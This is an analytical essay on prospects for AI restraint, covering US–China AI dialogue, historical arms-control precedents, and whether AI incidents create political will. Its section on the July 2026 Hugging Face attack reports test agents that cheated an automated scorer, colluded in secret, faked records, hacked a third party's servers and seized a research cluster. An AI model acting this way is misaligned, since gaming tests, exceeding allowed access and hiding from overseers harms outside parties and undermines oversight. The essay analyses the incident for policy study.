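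Koonin would accept narrow agreements where the harm is severe and few people would lose anything useful, for example on AI that designs biological weapons or attacks the systems controlling nuclear weapons. By contrast, he reports that his Hoover colleague Niall Ferguson, who has studied the history of nuclear arms control, considers the race dangerous enough to justify a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control.

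### Reassuring a rival without a treaty

States may also race because they fear what a rival would do with powerful AI, and that fear might lead them to attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States show it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. The proposal is meant to prevent a war and would not slow AI development.

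A promise alone would not be enough, because a country with overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, and its leaders could change or become more aggressive. A sacrifice made in advance to show good faith doesn't solve this either, because an aggressive government would also make it to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Patell and Guest see more potential in penalties that the United States would face only if it broke its word, such as losing assets it had placed with a third party. But the loss would have to outweigh the gains from dominating the world.

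The strongest assurance would be AI systems that could not, or would not, help overpower another country. Nobody can build these reliably yet. A rival would also have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed, which raises the same problems of tracking chips and finding hidden projects.

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. The United States could hold regular talks with rivals, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its models should behave, and place internal checks on government use of AI. They admit that these measures would not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would soon gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. The measures might be enough for a rival that was unsure whether such an advantage was possible, or whether the United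 States would gain it or use it. A rival that expected to catch up would need reassurance only until it did.

Uncertainty helps because it lowers the danger a rival perceives. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain any such advantage, and a 50% chance that it would then attack. The rival then sees a 12.5% chance of attack. Measures that halve the last of these three chances bring the danger down to about 6%. If the rival is certain that the advantage is possible and that the United States would gain it, the same measures reduce the danger only from 50% to 25%, which may still be high enough to start a war.

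Even if China trusted American intentions completely, the risk of misalignment would be unchanged, and China could still doubt that American companies could control the AI they were building.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, each government published a text establishing a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by the end of November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The two sides later set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

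The American text on the dialogue uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

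Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry says it is willing to keep talking to the United States but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

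By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen meeting produced one limit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said in an interview afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action. This is close to the narrow agreements Koonin favours, though outsiders would struggle to check whether a human really made a decision. It also restricts only how armies use AI, so both countries can keep making their models more capable. In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

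The September commitments don't limit training runs, chips or research either. They are only agreements to talk, so the fourth premise, which is about agreements on limits, was still accurate on the public record in early December. Talks could still make limits more likely. They resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, and shared testing methods might help each government see the same dangers, which in a stag hunt could matter more than a promise.

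Export controls have mixed effects on the chances of a deal. They keep chips in fewer countries, which Scher and Thiergart say would make verification easier. But Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own supply chain. If China succeeds, any agreement will need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Another promise to talk would be weak evidence that either country would accept limits. A trial inspection of one data centre in each country would be stronger evidence, because both governments would have to give up some secrecy.

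## What past restraint of dangerous technologies shows

Koonin argues from the history of climate treaties and expects a global AI agreement to fail, while Ferguson argues from the history of nuclear arms control and wants one quickly. Others go further than Koonin and say that nobody can hold back a useful technology. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* rejects this view and describes how people who hold it compare AI sceptics to the hand weavers who resisted mechanical looms.

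People who argue from history usually take a group of similar cases and count how often they ended in restraint. The result depends heavily on which cases they include. They will find very little restraint if they count only weapons that great powers thought decisive, and a lot if they count every abandoned invention. One solid case refutes the claim that restraint never happens, but showing that restraint is likely would take many cases and a fair way of choosing them.

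The comparison with nuclear weapons is the most popular, but critics object that AI is too different because it is software, private companies build it, and outsiders can't easily detect it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the comparison and thinks it can be useful despite the differences, and sometimes because of them. For example, it helps to know if a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. Past cases also supply concepts such as deterrence and show that governments once took very radical proposals seriously, but none of this establishes how likely restraint is.

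### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that restraint is more common than people think. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more study.

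He thinks people undercount restraint because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. When arms control fails, everyone can see the missiles, but few people hear about a design that was abandoned. Those who do tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

Sometimes that assumption is correct. Maas suggests that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries probably contributed a lot too. People may also overcount successes, because secret violations leave few traces. In the early 1980s, people could easily have counted the ban on biological weapons as a success, despite secret violations.

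AI Impacts, the research group Grace works for, looks for cases in which the temptation was real. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as situations where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises:

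- **Geoengineering.** Deliberately cooling the planet could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
- **Nuclear power.** Safety oversight has made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers could have tested COVID-19 vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, but the first such trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

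Social norms accounted for much of the restraint in these cases. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have faced much worse than a fine. But norms can weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject grew more than 20-fold in two years.

AI Impacts raises two doubts about applying these lessons to AI. First, it isn't clear that anyone could have profited much from the technologies that were restrained. The owner of a nuclear plant, for example, can't charge the public for cleaner air, while an AI company can charge for its models. Second, the world may be able to tolerate less failure with AI. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the amount of waste, but if one AI system could cause a global catastrophe, stopping even most of them would not be enough.

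### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would run all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. But the Soviet Union would first have to reveal its resources while the Americans revealed nothing, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that everyone destroy their atomic weapons within three months.

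Ten countries voted for the American plan in December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post, the commission ended in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

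Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that better policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. Stalin was determined to have a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure them would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's existence.

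The last problem affects arms control in general. Each side needs to see enough to catch cheating, but showing that much can leave a country open to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons.

The Baruch Plan is only one case. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, and cite a historian who speculated that if Stalin had died in 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They recommend learning from how leaders thought and reacted instead of treating the plan's failure as the main evidence.

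### Non-proliferation and START

Governments had more success with a less ambitious goal in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and committed the other members to forgo them and accept international inspections. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it.

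Hatz describes one explanation of why this treaty succeeded where Baruch's plan had failed. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both benefited from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. Baruch's plan had looked to the Soviet Union like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

START, signed in 1991, cut the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals and let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile bases. The negotiations took nine years, according to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Both countries kept thousands of warheads, so hiding a few would have gained them very little. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, draws hope in *Cold War to Code War* from the earlier SALT agreements because they showed that even bitter rivals can cooperate.

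That cooperation has not lasted. The two governments agreed in 2021 to extend New START, a 2010 treaty, for five years, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. Russia withdrew from the treaty's transparency process in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The extension ran out in February 2026.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

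Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The convention banned states from developing or keeping such weapons but provided no inspectors.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after defectors had described the programme to Western intelligence.

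The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violators because it wants to protect the diplomatic process. The United States did raise the outbreak with Moscow in 1980, but it couldn't prove a violation because the convention gave nobody an automatic right to inspect the site.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed the science for years. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

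By then DuPont, the largest manufacturer, supported international limits and was working on substitutes. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and the world has stopped using about 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls.

Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed that somebody was releasing a banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

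### Human cloning and gene editing

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The Council of Europe opened a ban on human cloning for signature less than a year later, and many countries passed their own laws. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human.

Restraint on heritable gene editing, which makes genetic changes that a child could pass on, has been less successful. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. One small team was enough to break the norm, and most scientists found out only after the birth. A court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

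### What the six cases have in common

The table compares the cases. The entries on cheating are rough judgements.

| Case | Who had to agree | How visible cheating was | Gain from cheating | Time to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The United States and the Soviet Union | Low without inspectors | Very large | None; talks failed within a year |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Most countries, led by the superpowers | Fairly high for big facilities | Large, but less for countries with a nuclear ally | 10 years from Ireland's first proposal |
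| START | The United States and the Soviet Union | High for missiles and bombers | Small | 9 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Most countries, above all the superpowers | Very low | Moderate, since the superpowers had nuclear weapons | Under 4 years |
| Montreal Protocol | The main producers, then everyone | High | Small once substitutes existed | 13 years from the first warning, 28 months from the report of the hole |
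| Human cloning and gene editing | Each country separately | Low before a birth | Small | Under a year for the European cloning ban |

Restraint held best when cheating brought little gain. Governments also agreed to it faster when nobody insisted on inspections. They negotiated the biological weapons ban, which had no inspections, in less than half the time START took, and the Soviet Union then broke the ban on an enormous scale. Anyone who wants a fast AI agreement will probably face pressure to give up inspections too.

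### Which cases AI resembles

AI shares two features with the successes. A handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips, much as a few manufacturers controlled CFCs and a few countries controlled nuclear materials. Governments also share an interest in survival. But chips give off no radiation to detect, and once someone releases a trained model, anyone can copy it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is harder to keep from other countries than nuclear technology is. A shared interest in survival also did not save the Baruch Plan, although many people in 1946 expected the next major war to wipe out cities.

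Private profit makes AI harder to restrain, but it doesn't rule out restraint. CFC manufacturers wanted profits too, and they could make money from the replacements. AI companies could do the same with narrow systems only if these were almost as useful as general ones, which Carlsmith doubts.

Military value is a bigger obstacle to restraint. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The cases above are consistent with this. The superpowers could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones, and START limited the nuclear arsenals they had already built.

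Emery-Xu and colleagues see a strong precedent for only one kind of multilateral agreement on powerful military technologies, the kind that combines non-proliferation with rules on use. A similar agreement on AI could keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states. But under terms like those of the nuclear bargain, the United States and China could both continue building more capable models, and either could lose control of one.

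AI's civilian uses also make it harder to restrict. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe how states may want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity and describes a complete ban on military AI as unlikely, but prohibitions on particular uses as possible. Automation is a discouraging precedent. Armies have used it since the Second World War, and Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* lists no international agreement that restricts it.

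AI research is also hard to observe, as Soviet biological research was, and people disagree about the danger, as they did about CFCs before 1985. But the heads of the leading AI companies say publicly that their product could be catastrophic, whereas CFC manufacturers spent years denying that theirs was dangerous. If governments believe the AI companies' leaders, the disagreement could end sooner.

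### Whether restraint would come in time

Pessimists can accept all these successes and reply that most came late or after serious harm. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima and six years after the Cuban missile crisis. The Montreal Protocol followed the discovery of the ozone hole, and Japan had used biological weapons in China decades before the ban on them. Human cloning is an exception because governments acted before anyone had succeeded at it, but they were giving up very little.

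A slow agreement would be worse for AI than it was for missiles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued through nine years of negotiations, as long as START took, the computing needed would fall by a factor of

3⁹ = 19,683.

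A model that needed 20,000 chips when the talks began would need about one when they ended, so controlling the chip supply would no longer help much. Over 28 months, the time between the report of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, the number of chips needed would fall by a factor of about 13. The estimate may not hold for that long, but the comparison shows why the pace of ordinary treaty-making worries people.

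Opportunities for faster action sometimes arise. Zaidi and Dafoe think radical proposals can become official policy when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and world politics is in crisis. But the opportunity in 1946 was brief, and by the middle of that year the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control of nuclear weapons. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can also create opportunities for arms control, because they make rivals less certain what to expect from each other.

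Governments can also act without waiting for a treaty. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. The pause lasted almost three years, which is longer than the one or two extra years that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk from AI. It also had problems that an AI pause could share. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history the next month.

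History therefore does not support the claim that dangerous technologies always get built. It better supports a narrower pessimism, that rival powers are unlikely to agree quickly on lasting, verified limits to a technology that is profitable, has great military value and has no good substitute. They did not do so in any of the six cases. There is better precedent for a short pause, the halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958, but the countries involved could detect each other's large explosions from abroad, and no equally reliable way exists to detect a secret training run.

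## Whether a serious AI incident would create political will

Many people expect governments to act once an AI system does something frightening enough, much as the discovery of the ozone hole helped bring about a treaty. The fifth premise is that this will not happen soon enough.

Four things must happen for such a warning shot to have this effect. People must notice it, attribute it to AI and read it as a sign of worse to come, and decision-makers must then adopt a measure that fits the danger. If each step has a 70% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, an incident has a 24% chance of getting through all four. With three independent incidents, the chance that at least one gets through is 56%. But the incidents may not be independent, because a second could remind people of the first, or people could already be used to such things by the time it happens.

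### How a warning can fail

Holly Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it has decided this would minimise costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a bad software update, and by the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest. Even people who accepted the real cause might argue about whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

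Experts can also disagree about what an event means. Elmore says AI safety researchers used to agree that catching a model in strategic deception would be a reason to stop everything. When an Anthropic experiment showed something like it, they argued about whether it was what they had meant. Some of that caution was reasonable, since behaviour in a contrived experiment is weaker evidence than behaviour in ordinary use. But the experiment didn't lead to a stop, and Elmore thinks the public got used to chatbots that lie.

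A strong response can also be the wrong one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had no part in them. Physicists warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and the United States eventually built one. A government that has just seen how powerful AI is might likewise decide to build more of it.

Elmore thinks an incident moves people to act only if they already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT moved her in this way, though most people who tried it did not respond as she did. She had thought for years about whether machines could master language, and within months of first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation she had left her job and founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development.

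### The fire alarm argument

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the difference to the fear of looking foolish. Each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, so everyone sees only calm people.

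A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without losing face, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would never produce such a signal, because people could always argue about what an advance meant. When a computer won at chess, for example, it partly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. In 1901, two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away.

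The essay is about how people judge whether human-level AI is near, so it applies only indirectly to incidents that do visible harm. Its predictions have also only partly held up. Yudkowsky wrote that there would never be a time before the end when people could call such AI imminent without fear of embarrassment. By late 2026, company heads and senators were discussing superintelligence in public, and the American president had adopted the term. However, experts still disagree about how close it is, as Yudkowsky expected. One reader added that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, which suggests that preparation can partly substitute for an alarm.

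### COVID-19 and gain-of-function research

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares thinks governments have already failed an easier test. In 2021 he told people to treat the pandemic as a practice run for AI. He argued that if they could not get the world to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, they should not expect the world to restrain AI.

Soares (2022) argues in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that banning gain-of-function research should have been easier than regulating AI. The pandemic had killed millions of people, governments often paid for the research, and few scientists had a stake in it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet he saw almost no progress toward a ban. He considers whether sensible advisers were too junior and would have more influence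 in 20 years, but he doubts that they would change much.

One commenter asked Soares whether he would reconsider if governments restricted such research within a year. The U.S. government did act, but it took more than a year. An executive order in May 2025 suspended some federal funding, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed in July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for work that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. An independent body will review borderline proposals. Researchers who fail to report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

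In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on this research. But the policy does not stop privately funded work, which would take a new law, and it can only encourage other countries to follow. It may also cover too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology says the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

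Soares was therefore wrong if he meant that nothing would come of the pandemic, but right that the world would not quickly agree on a ban. One country did stop funding the research, but only more than six years after the pandemic began. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubled every four months, it would double 18 times in six years.

COVID-19 was also not a clear enough warning to support his argument well. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, so many people had no reason to see the pandemic as a warning about research. The administration that banned the funding blames a laboratory leak. The government had moved much faster in 2014, when the cause was obvious. That summer, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody fell ill, but by October the government had paused funding for some gain-of-function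 studies. It lifted the pause in December 2017.

### When disasters change the law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's 1998 paper *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* finds that such events can change which issues dominate the agenda, but that the outcome depends heavily on organised groups. Groups that want change use the event to promote their cause, while their opponents try to limit its influence.

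In 1937 a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. About eight months later, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed an oil pollution law 17 months later. In both cases Congress had been arguing about reform for years, and the disaster gave existing proposals the support they had lacked.

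Soares's critics add that governments fixed the Y2K computer bug and started tracking dangerous asteroids without waiting for a disaster. One defender replied that AI is harder than anything governments have managed before. How convincing the reply is depends on which measures are needed. The 1938 drug law is a fair precedent for compulsory safety tests, but no law passed after a single disaster comes close to the worldwide halt that MIRI wants.

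### The attack on Hugging Face

The hack of July 2026 illustrates these steps. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly a research model it did not intend to release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible because the test was flawed. Many of the agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

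OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. But about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Some noted that this was outside their task but carried on.

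OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating. They believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them, and METR's investigators concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

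Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious the problem was, and testing soon resumed.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days after it began. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that its own agents were the attackers (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

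Outsiders still know only part of what happened. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse most of the records. OpenAI limited their inquiry to events up to 13 July, which excluded the following week, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though METR says it removed nothing important without a note saying so. In November, Wiblin was still asking Congress to obtain a full account of the cluster takeover under oath.

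### How people read the attack

OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected to find a few agents stealing answers but found hundreds working together. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and some faked parts of their own records. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives her impression that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full takeover. In November Christiano said that the past three to six months had looked roughly as one might expect shortly before something really bad.

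Others were less alarmed. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the AI "was just completing a task", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour.

The facts fit both accounts, because the agents pursued a score and showed no sign of seeking power. Christiano worries that the pursuit of scores could itself lead to a takeover. People who already knew that argument could see the attack as partial confirmation, while others could see a company that had secured its test badly. Better isolation would fix a badly secured test, but if training produces agents that will attack a third party for a score, developers may need time to change how they train them. OpenAI concluded that it had failed at alignment as much as at security, according to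 CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

### What followed by December

A lot happened in AI politics after July, but some of it had started earlier or had other causes.

| Development in 2026 | Date | Link to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act introduced | June | None, since it came first |
| Commerce Department acts against two Anthropic models | June | None, since it came first |
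| OpenAI tightens security and delays training | July–August | Direct, though OpenAI also cites the abilities of its Astra model |
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | September | Unclear |
| White House accord | 29 September | Probable, since companies promised to stop their models from hacking other systems |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | 30 November | Weak, since Amodei says no incident prompted it |

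Wiblin follows Congress closely, but his view that the hack and Coxon's resignation did most to build support there is a judgement, and nobody can know what would have happened that autumn with only one of the two events. Coxon's public warning may have persuaded people partly because the hack had made it easier to believe. The warning may also have helped legislators understand why the hack, a technical story about test scores, mattered.

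Polls do not show that the attack changed public opinion much. Wiblin's post-election figures have no earlier baseline, and concern was already high. In 2023, a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development, the same share that Wiblin cites. The polls' questions differ too much to measure a small change, but the results make a large one unlikely. The attack more likely changed how urgent the issue seemed, especially to people in Washington and at AI companies.

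The first two steps therefore succeeded, though OpenAI took ten days to tell the public that its agents were responsible. The third step succeeded with many specialists and some politicians, but the fourth had mostly failed by early December. OpenAI's new security measures and the accord's promise about hacking deal with the kind of attack that had just happened. Neither would give researchers the extra time Amodei and Christiano think they need, and no federal law required anything more.

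But less than five months had passed. Congress would act in March 2027 if it took as long as it did over the 1938 drug law, and in December 2027 if it took as long as it did after the Exxon Valdez spill. Either would be fast for legislation, but might still be too late if companies can fully automate AI research in 2027, as Wiblin thinks possible.

### The next incident

A more shocking incident could speed up the political response. Wiblin suggests that it might be another hack in which the agents seek lasting power or interrupt services that ordinary people use. The worst cases he imagines are AI disabling critical infrastructure or causing a pandemic. He expects politics to change afterwards. Legislators have so far tried to interfere with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want them to interfere. Many more politicians who know little about AI would also join the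 debate, and a simple demand such as a ban on superintelligence would win support more easily than a technical one. A stronger measure could then pass quickly, with less time to check that it would work.

Clear warnings may also become rarer as AI improves. Cotra thinks the attack on Hugging Face could be the last warning this clear. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have hidden and that a later group might. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

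## How predictions of inaction can mislead or come true

All five premises are forecasts of how people will behave. Forecasters can expect too little of people because they forget that danger makes people act. A forecast of inaction can also help cause that inaction by discouraging people who would otherwise have acted.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argues that people predicting a disaster often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent it. He calls this sleepwalk bias. One of his examples is Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution.

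Schubert thinks the bias arises partly because it is easier to extend a trend than to work out who will try to stop it. People also confuse warnings with predictions. A warning describes what will happen unless people act, while a prediction takes their likely actions into account. Christiano's coin flip is a warning in this sense and his 10% for the coming year is a prediction, so anyone who treats the coin flip as a prediction will think him more pessimistic than he is.

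Speakers have a reason to present a warning about what would happen without precautions as a flat prediction of disaster. Everyone expects some precautions, so the conditional warning is easy to ignore. The flat prediction is more alarming, and if it alarms people enough to prevent the disaster, it turns out to be false.

The Y2K bug may be an example of a self-defeating prediction. Many computers stored years as two digits, and engineers predicted widespread failures when 1999 ended. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. But some countries that had done much less also had few problems, so the prediction may have been partly wrong from the start. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the warning helped prevent it or was a false alarm.

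Sometimes no single forecast can be right. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts, and it acts only when experts put the risk above 50%. If they announce 60%, the government acts and the risk falls to 10%, but if they announce 10%, it does nothing and the risk stays at 60%. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* therefore recommends conditional predictions. The experts can announce both figures with their conditions and be right whatever the government does.

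Schubert's evidence for the bias is a handful of examples, and readers countered with the First World War, the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. He replied that he was claiming only that people sleepwalk into disasters less often than others expect. Showing that would require collecting and checking a fair sample of old predictions, which one reader suggested but admitted would be hard.

### Barnett's forecast of a strong response

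In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) applied a similar argument to AI. He thought many stories about AI catastrophe rested on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In one such story, written by Marius Hobbhahn in 2022, a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, and the public forgets such incidents as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert had objected that an attack by a new technology that grows more powerful every year would worry people much more than an oil spill, which they understand.

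In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and took over one of OpenAI's own clusters, which was a fair test of that scenario. Although nobody died, companies promised at the White House two months later to stop their models from hacking other systems. This was closer to what Schubert expected than to what Hobbhahn expected.

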